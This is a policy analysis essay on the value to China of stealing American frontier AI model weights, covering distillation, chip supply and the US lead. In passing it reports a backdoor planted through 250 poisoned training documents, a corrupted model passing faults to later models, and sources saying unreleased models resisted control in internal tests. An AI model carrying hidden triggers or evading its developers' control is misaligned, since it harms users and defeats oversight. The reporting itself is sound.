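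According to Lohn, AI companies also have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws in other people's software. A spy who copied that list could use it for attacks without running the stolen model.

A government may also want to know what its rival can do. Lohn probably overstated the case when he argued that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do, because it could not try the model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic was giving more than 40 organisations access to the model, and a Chinese agent inside any of them might have tested it without access to the weights. Anthropic also published test results about a month after it began using the model internally, according to Buck and Anders' *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

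Buck, a safety researcher, guesses in the post that working inside a leading AI company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His estimate covers the information he cares about, and an intelligence service would look for different secrets. Still, it suggests that much of what insiders know becomes public fairly soon.

The formula also covers only a single theft. A thief with lasting access could take each new model as it appeared. In the case of the unreleased model and the narrow gap, regular thefts would cut China's lag behind the laboratory's internal models from seven months to two for as long as the access lasted. RAND has observed that state intruders often remain in a network for years, so this is a realistic possibility.

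The same access would allow sabotage. Delaney and Acharya (2025) warn in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a corrupted model could pass its faults on to later models it helps train. That would slow American laboratories without giving China any new capability.

### Why competitive Chinese models make theft less valuable

The closer Chinese laboratories get to American ones, the less time they would save by stealing a model. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Assuming a two-month delay, stealing a newly released model would have gained China 12 months when the gap was widest and two months when it was narrowest.

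The gap has also tended to close again after widening. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance and sells the resulting model widely, and its competitors then work out what it did and build their own version. Stealing the model's weights would let a competitor catch up sooner, but it isn't necessary for catching up.

Claude Mythos Preview is a rough test case, because a model that good at hacking is an obvious target for a state. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company's Logan Graham expected others to release similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months later, in August, and it nearly tied with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's browser tests.

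If Anthropic began using Mythos Preview in early March, as the dates from Buck and Anders imply, a thief who set out then and needed two months would have been ready in early May, about three months before GLM-5.3. On Epoch's broader hacking index, where GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months, the same theft would have gained five or six months. Even three months with better hacking tools could be very useful to an intelligence service, but the advantage would have been temporary.

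Being a few months behind may also matter less to China than Americans assume, because its strategy does not depend on having the most capable models. Lohn told the commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China wants its models used as widely as possible. It offers free models that are good enough for many purposes, which undercuts American services and weakens the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Even large American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data private.

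Lohn adds that Beijing distrusts American technology. The Chinese government blocks American AI services, and when he testified, China had not bought any of the advanced American chips that Washington had recently cleared for export. It may fear that a foreign supplier would cut it off in a crisis, or that a foreign model contains hidden triggers. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant such a trigger. A cautious government would also worry about hidden triggers in a stolen model.

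China still has some interest in American AI. Lohn calls its incentives "mixed" and notes that Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. A stolen model could also help China win more users for its AI, even if it isn't trying to lead at the frontier. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an article for The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney suggest that Chinese companies could use distillation to transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller models and sell these for much less than American companies charge.

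### The unreleased model as the real target

Covino and Delaney wrote the article while working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that the main danger is the theft of internal models, including products still in testing and specialised systems for AI research. They expected such models to become attractive targets as China closed the gap, which they put at seven to ten months.

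This is right in the sense that a narrower gap gives a thief more reason to target unreleased models in particular. In the table, when the gap falls from eight months to four, the gain from stealing a released model drops from six months to two, and the gain from stealing an unreleased one drops from nine to five. Both thefts become less valuable, but the unreleased model goes from 1.5 times as valuable as the released one to 2.5 times. Delaney and Acharya make a similar point when they write that a country wanting to move from close follower to the front would have to steal models before their release.

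How much this matters depends on how far internal models are ahead of released ones, and the evidence on that is uneven. Buck and Anders give two examples of large gaps. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and longest stage of its training, about seven months before release. It also kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Both figures probably overstate what a thief would have gained, because the models were unfinished at the start of those periods. Someone who stole GPT-4 straight after pretraining would have had to do the remaining training.

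Buck and Anders think that competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. The Mythos models took longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that draft announcements that leaked in late March described the model as fully trained and very expensive to run. The drafts set out a slow release because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the public got a model of this class in June, when Anthropic announced Fable 5. That was about three months after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 still blocked high-risk hacking requests.

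Anthropic also has a stronger model, Model 2, which it uses heavily for coding and generating data but does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2's lead in capability seems modest. Anthropic's risk report, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

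OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's successive models predict text that they did not see in training. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

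In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi sees a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The perplexity scores cover only pretraining, not the later training that turned models into reasoners, and they can't be converted directly into months of progress.

The newest evidence points to a larger internal lead. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. In one example she gives, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem more than 150 years old. Mills does not name her sources or give a lead in months, and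 employees who worry about safety may pay most attention to the most alarming models. But success on problems that the public models had not solved suggests a real difference.

The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release, according to Mills, and some people inside them want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If companies did that, the formula would understate the value of a theft, because it measures China's catch-up time from the day of release, when competitors can begin to study the model. Competitors cannot test an unreleased model or copy its outputs, and may take much longer to match it.

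Lohn cited the restricted availability of Mythos as one reason China's motives for theft had grown, along with the advantage such models give in hacking. A company that withholds a dangerous model thus makes its weights more attractive to steal. This added attraction lasts only until Chinese laboratories build a comparable model.

Unreleased models also have drawbacks for a thief. Developers change them often, so a copy may soon be out of date. Mills' sources also say that the most advanced ones have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and a thief would have the same trouble while knowing less about how the model was made. Still, the second premise is much stronger for these models than for those on sale, which China can usually match within months.

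### Whether a thin lead makes each month worth more

A second reply is that any loss matters to a country with a small lead. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks was arguing against a regulator that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He was not discussing stolen weights, but his reasoning should also apply to months lost through theft.

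By Sacks' own estimates, the American lead had grown by the time he said that every month counted. In January 2025, just after the release of DeepSeek-R1, he put it at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He issued another warning in July 2026, when Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a ranking of front-end coding, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, points out that while in the White House he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which could help competitors catch up.

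His inconsistency does not show that the argument is wrong. Let V(L) be the value to the United States of leading by L months. A theft that shortens the lead by m months reduces that value by V(L) − V(L − m). If every month of lead has the same value, the loss is the same whether the United States leads by four months or 14. Theft does more harm when the lead is short only if the last few remaining months of lead are worth more than the months lost before them.

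A narrow gap reduces the number of months a thief gains, so each month would have to be worth much more for the theft to be as valuable as before. For the unreleased model in the table, the gain falls from nine months to five, so each month would have to be worth 80 percent more. For the released model, the gain falls from six months to two, so each month would have to be worth three times as much.

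Losing two months does not necessarily do more harm when the lead is four months than when it is two years, even though two months are half of the shorter lead and only a twelfth of the longer one.

A better reason to guard the weights is that most of the value may lie in being first, in which case the months just before China overtakes the United States matter most. But stealing a released model cannot put China in front, and stealing an unreleased one would at best put it ahead of what the public can use. The American developer would still have its own copy and would be working on the next model, so China could overtake it only by improving the stolen model faster than the developer improved the original.

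A month of lead can also be worth more when the lead is short, if the country ahead needs a minimum amount of time for some task. If repairing the software flaws that a new model can find takes three months, a theft that cuts the lead from four months to two leaves some flaws open to attack, while a theft that cuts it from 14 months to 12 still leaves time to repair them. This argument holds only for tasks with such a minimum, and the size of the effect depends on how long the repairs take.

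The remaining reason is that AI research may speed up. Buck and Anders note that two months of information would cover far more progress if AI systems were doing much of the research. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce many advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A lead of even a few months could then put a stolen model far ahead of anything China had. Buck and Anders suggest that the leading company might also release less because it would face less pressure from competitors. Faster research would make each month of a lead more valuable, whether the lead was four months or 14.

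## How Chinese laboratories got close: own research, copied outputs and American chips

How well guarding model weights protects the American lead depends partly on how Chinese laboratories keep catching up. If they do it unaided, guarding weights protects little of the lead. If they do it by training on the outputs of American models, weight security does not prevent this, and the gap might widen if American companies stopped it.

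The size of the gap cannot show which of these is true. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate China's own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States. They count smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and espionage as American contributions.

### How distillation works

A developer who wants to distil a stronger model picks a skill, such as repairing software, and prepares thousands of tasks that require it. The stronger model, called the teacher, answers them. The developer throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code and keeping only the programs that work. The developer then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining answers, raising the probability that the student gives to each token in them.

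The original method, from 2015, used more information, because the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, points out that outside customers cannot do this because American companies show them only the text, not the probabilities.

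*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents published in The Straits Times, describes a small case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

The student's size limits what it can absorb. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen2.5 models of several sizes that learned from its outputs. The scores are in percent, and the size is the number of weights, in billions, that a model uses for each token:

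| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student did fairly well on MATH but scored less than half as much as the teacher on the other two tests. A single benchmark can therefore make distillation look far more complete than it is. Distilled models also tend to be weak at recalling facts.

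### What the weights contain that outputs do not

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including skills that nobody has thought to test. A distiller has to train its own model, and gets only an imitation of the skills it asked about. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many outputs the distiller collects and how much computing power it has for training. A thief skips that training and could also see the model's full output probabilities, which outside customers never see and which would make any later distillation more effective.

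Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for such methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A distilled model can imitate some of what the original model learned through reinforcement learning, but to improve further it has to learn from its own attempts.

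*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, concludes that copied outputs mainly give reinforcement learning a good starting point. A model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from, and a few worked examples are enough for it to start succeeding. A laboratory without such examples can have its own model try each problem many times, train it on the correct attempts and repeat, but this takes more computing power. The researcher has an interest in defending distillation because Zyphra uses it too.

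Whether a distiller can ever overtake its teacher is disputed. In July 2026, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost, quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let China get ahead. The Information reported instead that the ban was meant to avoid angering the White House. Lambert thinks overtaking is unlikely but possible. He notes that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company.

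In any case, a distiller cannot copy an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2, because it has no way to question it.

### The evidence of large-scale copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the activity concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can serve as scores for reinforcement learning.

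Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests also matched the company's product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make it less likely that Anthropic misidentified the companies, though it has not published the underlying records.

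The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, it counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months. Alibaba alone accounted for more than 151 million in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both.

That same month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.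 DeepSeek allegedly used such data for V3 and R1. By mid-2026, Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

According to CNN, the agencies called distillation "the critical core" of these companies' model development because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies find American outputs useful, but it cannot show how much worse their models would be without those outputs.

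SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to the think tank's October 2026 report "Minding the Gap", is more cautious. It presents Anthropic's February and June figures, which total at least 44.8 million exchanges, as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and warns that "convergence does not establish causation". Its chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows China's lag falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. Benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of the narrowing came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

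Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, and their writing measurably resembles that of American models. This is consistent with the accusations of deliberate copying, but the internet now contains so much text from American chatbots that a model could acquire some of these traits from ordinary web data.

### How much the copied data could do

Lambert estimated that if each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's comparable training set had 20 billion tokens. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, but did not consider it a crucial factor in Chinese progress.

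He regarded DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, which may be too dismissive. At the length he assumed, they would hold 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But DeepSeek used some of the exchanges for grading and for rewriting politically sensitive answers, so fewer tokens were useful for reasoning.

The number of exchanges with Claude is a poor guide to which Chinese company did best. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many as DeepSeek in Anthropic's February count, yet the Chinese models that CAISI and UK AISI found closest to the frontier in 2026 came from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. This comparison does not clear DeepSeek of copying, because it may have relied more on other American models. But it suggests that a laboratory needs skill and computing power to turn copied answers into a good model. Lambert says that training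 on the outputs of some teacher models unexpectedly makes the student model worse.

### Denials and the dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In response to the September advisory, its embassy in Washington accused the United States of "hyping" distillation to attack China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and scientific strength. These statements, as CNN quotes them, do not address the account data. Chinese officials had been more practical in private talks in July, a US official told Reuters. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

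Distillation is a common technique and is not illegal in itself. American laboratories use it to train smaller models from their own large ones. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies considered the Chinese campaigns a breach of their terms of service because the aim was to train competing models. The use of fraudulent accounts is a separate issue from the training method.

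The most specific dispute is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Moonshot denied the administration's distillation charges, and several AI researchers doubted that the charges were technically plausible.

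The dates support some of that doubt. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on July 16, at most about six weeks later. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough length for a large training run, and Kimi K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion weights. Fable's outputs are therefore not a plausible main source of Kimi K3's abilities, though Moonshot could plausibly have used them in a late round of training. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how fast a company can change its source. Moonshot could also have used older models, since the agencies date its distillation to mid-2025 at the latest.

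### Chinese research on efficiency

Chinese laboratories have also published methods that other researchers use, including several that save computing power. DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. A language model normally stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in a conversation. DeepSeek's method compresses these numbers, so the same chips can handle longer conversations or more users.

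DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Older methods often train a second model, called a critic, to estimate how well the first one should do. GRPO removes the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

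If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A laboratory that uses GRPO does not have to use chips to run a critic.

DeepSeek also tested whether a model could learn to reason without copied examples. In the R1 paper, it took a model that had completed only the first stage of training and trained it further with reinforcement learning alone, using no worked examples. The model learned to reason, though less efficiently and with somewhat rough results. This is good evidence that a Chinese laboratory could create a reasoning model without copying another model's reasoning. It doesn't prove complete independence, because R1 was built on V3, and the American agencies allege that DeepSeek used American outputs for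 V3 as well.

Kyle Chan told a House committee on China in written testimony that distillation did not fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to innovations that American researchers recognise. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He also describes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating AI agents as homegrown, and expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

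But good research does not necessarily narrow the gap, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and American companies can adopt them. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. To catch up through research alone, China would have to improve faster than the United States or keep its best methods secret. Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with few chips will innovate faster, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing power and richer companies can pay more for talent.

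Chinese laboratories also benefit from rebuilding American advances from public clues. Some companies that built reasoning models after o1 needed several times less computing power, according to Epoch AI.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese laboratories do much of their work on American hardware. Some of this hardware is legal to buy, some is smuggled, and the largest share of the foreign supply is rented, according to 80,000 Hours. American export rules have let Chinese companies rent, in other countries, the Nvidia chips they may not buy. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

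According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Kratsios said that Moonshot had almost certainly trained its Kimi model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. In leaked comments to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. He had a reason to stress the shortage to investors, but his remark is consistent with Chinese laboratories looking for chips abroad.

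Distillation and access to chips reinforce each other. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, since the laboratory has to train a model on the outputs it collects. Distillation also lets a laboratory achieve more with each chip, because it can skip some of the trial and error that went into the original model.

### Estimates of distillation's share

Nobody has directly measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. That would require training the same model with and without American outputs, and no Chinese laboratory has published such a comparison for its best model. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic attributes the progress to Chinese talent and loopholes in export controls as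 well as distillation.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the most explicit estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute started with the top American laboratories' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. Using evidence such as the R1 distillation experiments, it then estimated that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the lead that researchers observe.

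A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same number of months, each is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months, and a gain of 6.5 months equals two doublings, or four times as many chips. Epoch AI similarly concluded, from different evidence that it calls patchy, that distillation may reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

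The institute's figures allow for little Chinese advantage in research. If Chinese laboratories got twice as much out of each chip as American ones, that alone would account for 3.25 of the 6.5 months, leaving only 3.25 to distillation. ChinaTalk considers such an advantage unlikely and suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from American work once cheaper training data, borrowed ideas and theft are included. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. These estimates agree on the rough size of the effect, but they all rest on little evidence.

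Attempts to stop distillation are a more direct test. Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind after his ban, but gave no figure. Anthropic says its new defences, which include hiding more of Claude's reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it does not expect the effect to last. Even a 99 percent cut to 180 million messages would leave 1.8 million. If these were as long as Lambert assumed, they would hold 18 to 45 billion tokens, though text without the reasoning is less useful. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

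By November 2026 the gap seemed to be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates that it could grow to as much as nine months, up from three to six. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47, though Artificial Analysis had changed its method. Washington had also tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, and Z.ai reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. The wider gap therefore shows that Chinese progress may depend on American inputs, but not which input matters more.

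### What each explanation means for guarding weights

| Main source of Chinese progress | If the United States blocks it | Value of guarding weights |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | There is little to block, and China keeps catching up | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones |
| Distillation | The gap widens | Limited while copying continues, higher once it stops |
| American chips | Chinese training slows | Higher, because theft replaces expensive training |

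All three sources contribute, and they affect one another. The institute estimates that stealing a newly released model gains a thief 4.5 months, which is the 6.5-month gap minus two months to steal and adapt the model. If ending distillation widened the gap to 13 months, the same theft would gain 11 months. Stealing an unreleased model three months ahead of the public ones would gain 7.5 months with the 6.5-month gap and 14 months with the wider one.

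Stopping distillation, for example by hiding a model's reasoning, would therefore give a determined state more reason to steal the weights, especially if they are poorly protected. The case for guarding weights to preserve America's lead is weakest if China can keep up through its own research, and stronger if China depends on American outputs that it may soon lose.

A shortage of chips has a similar effect, although it also limits how widely China could use a stolen model.

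## Whether a stolen model would give a decisive advantage

A stolen model is useful only to someone with the chips to run it, and China has far fewer of them than the United States. How much the shortage matters depends on what China would want from a theft. It might want to match America's best model, to pull ahead, or to win so completely that the United States could never recover. Theft can plausibly help China match the United States, but the fourth premise of the national-lead rationale is that it could give China a decisive advantage.

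### Matching, overtaking and winning for good

Stealing a model's weights lets the thief match the developer only briefly, because the developer keeps improving the original. If the thief needs two months to get the copy running, the developer will have had two more months to improve its model.

A country that steals a model needs some other advantage to overtake the developer. With more chips, it could run more copies of the model and get more work out of it. Its army, laboratories or factories could adopt the model faster. It could also use the model in ways that the owner avoids. For example, a Chinese intelligence service could ignore Anthropic's limits on hacking, which would put China ahead in that one field, provided that American agencies held back.

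To make a victory permanent, the winner must also stop its rival from catching up later. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that China is too advanced in chip manufacturing and too committed to AI for anyone to stop it entirely, short of a war that would ruin both sides. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, likewise expects China to reach advanced AI within a handful of years whatever Washington does. If the United States cannot shut China out even though it has most of the world's AI chips, China would find it harder still to shut out the United States. But both writers assume that a country a few years behind can still catch up, which might not be true if AI greatly sped up its own development.

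### Greenblatt's argument that theft will happen anyway

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had already expected the United States and China to be close when transformative AI arrived, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. He therefore mostly disagreed with people who concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that the gap would be smaller than expected, as he explained in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, a LessWrong post from around the end of January 2025. If such AI came soon, he thought, American companies would not have adequate security, and China would probably steal their models and methods. He expected the United States to do the same if a Chinese company took the lead and kept its weights private.

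His forecast depends on how capable the AI is:

| AI system | Security Greenblatt expects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the labor in AI research ten times faster | Perhaps SL3 or lower | Easy to steal, though states may not yet give it top priority |
| Outperforms the top human experts | Perhaps SL4 or lower | Probably stolen |
| Far beyond human ability | Higher, partly because AI systems help to build it | Probably not stolen, even if a state makes an unprecedented effort |

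A short calculation shows why R1 barely changed his forecast. Let q be the chance of a theft, G the gap if China relies on its own laboratories, and A the adaptation time. Then:

expected gap = (1 − q) × G + q × A

The following numbers are illustrative and not Greenblatt's. If China has an 80 percent chance of stealing the model and would need 2 months to adapt it, a gap that would be 12 months without theft becomes an expected gap of 4 months. If Chinese laboratories improve enough to cut the gap without theft to 6 months, the expected gap falls only to 2.8 months. Their progress makes little difference because China would probably have stolen the model anyway.

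Greenblatt concedes in his post that stronger Chinese competition makes security look somewhat less appealing, and makes it harder to win political support for. The formula also shows why security would be less appealing. In the example, security that halves the chance of theft adds 4 months to the expected American lead when G is 12 months, but only 1.6 months when G is 6 months. Greenblatt adds that competitive Chinese laboratories would probably adapt a stolen model faster. He still considers even small improvements in security important, and he wants a high level of security in place before anyone builds superintelligence, ideally well before.

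The argument depends on theft being likely. Security at American laboratories seems about as weak as Lohn expected, if most of them are still moving from SL2 to SL3. But nobody has confirmed that a state has stolen frontier weights, and Lohn thought China's motives had been limited until recently. If q is only 20 percent, halving G from 12 months to six cuts the expected gap from 10 months to 5.2, so R1 should have changed the forecast a great deal.

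If both countries end up with the same early models, as Greenblatt expects, he thinks compute (the supply of chips), adaptation time and how well each side uses the models will decide which does better. He ranks compute first, partly because AI systems can speed up adaptation and use. He therefore wants export controls to cover the chips that run models as well as those suited to large training runs.

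One reader replied that the country with more chips might not win a war. If two countries had the same superintelligence, and one had a fifth of the other's computing power but ten times as many drones, it is hard to say which would win.

### Heim's case for total computing power

Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI hardware, reached a similar view of chips without assuming any theft. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that parity would not be decisive. A country with few chips can concentrate them on one important project. The shortage matters more when the country wants to run the model for millions of users, test many ideas at once or support several leading companies.

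Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees who work like remote colleagues. Each needs computing power, so a country with ten times as much can employ ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. Their work makes the economy grow, which helps pay for more chips. Stealing a model gives a country better virtual employees, but not the computing power to run more of them.

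He forecast parity too early, since estimates from 2026 still put Chinese models months behind. The error barely weakens his argument, which is about how much parity would be worth if China reached it.

More chips can also make the same model perform better. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* says that reasoning models improve predictably when they spend longer on a problem. A developer with many chips can let each copy think for longer, while a thief with few chips has to run fewer copies or accept worse answers. The article adds that American companies can use DeepSeek's efficient training methods on far more chips, and so build stronger models than DeepSeek could.

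### How many chips China could put behind a stolen model

The United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The American share is much larger than China's on every estimate, but the estimates count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where chips ended up, while its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) tracks who owns them. Some figures are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

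| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity, spring 2025 | 77% | 12% | RAND |
| Location of AI computing power supplied since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Ownership at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented chips | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Production in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | Epoch AI |

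Heim wrote that the United States has a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power over China, though the shares in his own chart imply a ratio of about six to one. 80,000 Hours puts it at 16 to one. The true ratio is hard to determine because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and those chips aren't counted as China's in a tally by location or owner.

These ratios compare whole countries, but a government with a stolen model could concentrate its chips on that model. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's computing power. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone used 1.74 million at that time, and that the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million.

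If Beijing pooled every AI chip in the country, it could therefore give a stolen model about as much computing power as OpenAI had. That is close to the situation in *AI 2027*. But pooling would mean taking chips from almost everyone else in China and getting many scattered sites to work together. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

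A single Chinese laboratory would be much worse off. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang Yushuo of the Chinese news service Yicai reports on minutes of an investor meeting with Liang Wenfeng that put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. If those chips are roughly comparable to H100s, OpenAI had nearly 90 times as much computing power half a year earlier. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes are genuine.

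### Running a model takes less than training one

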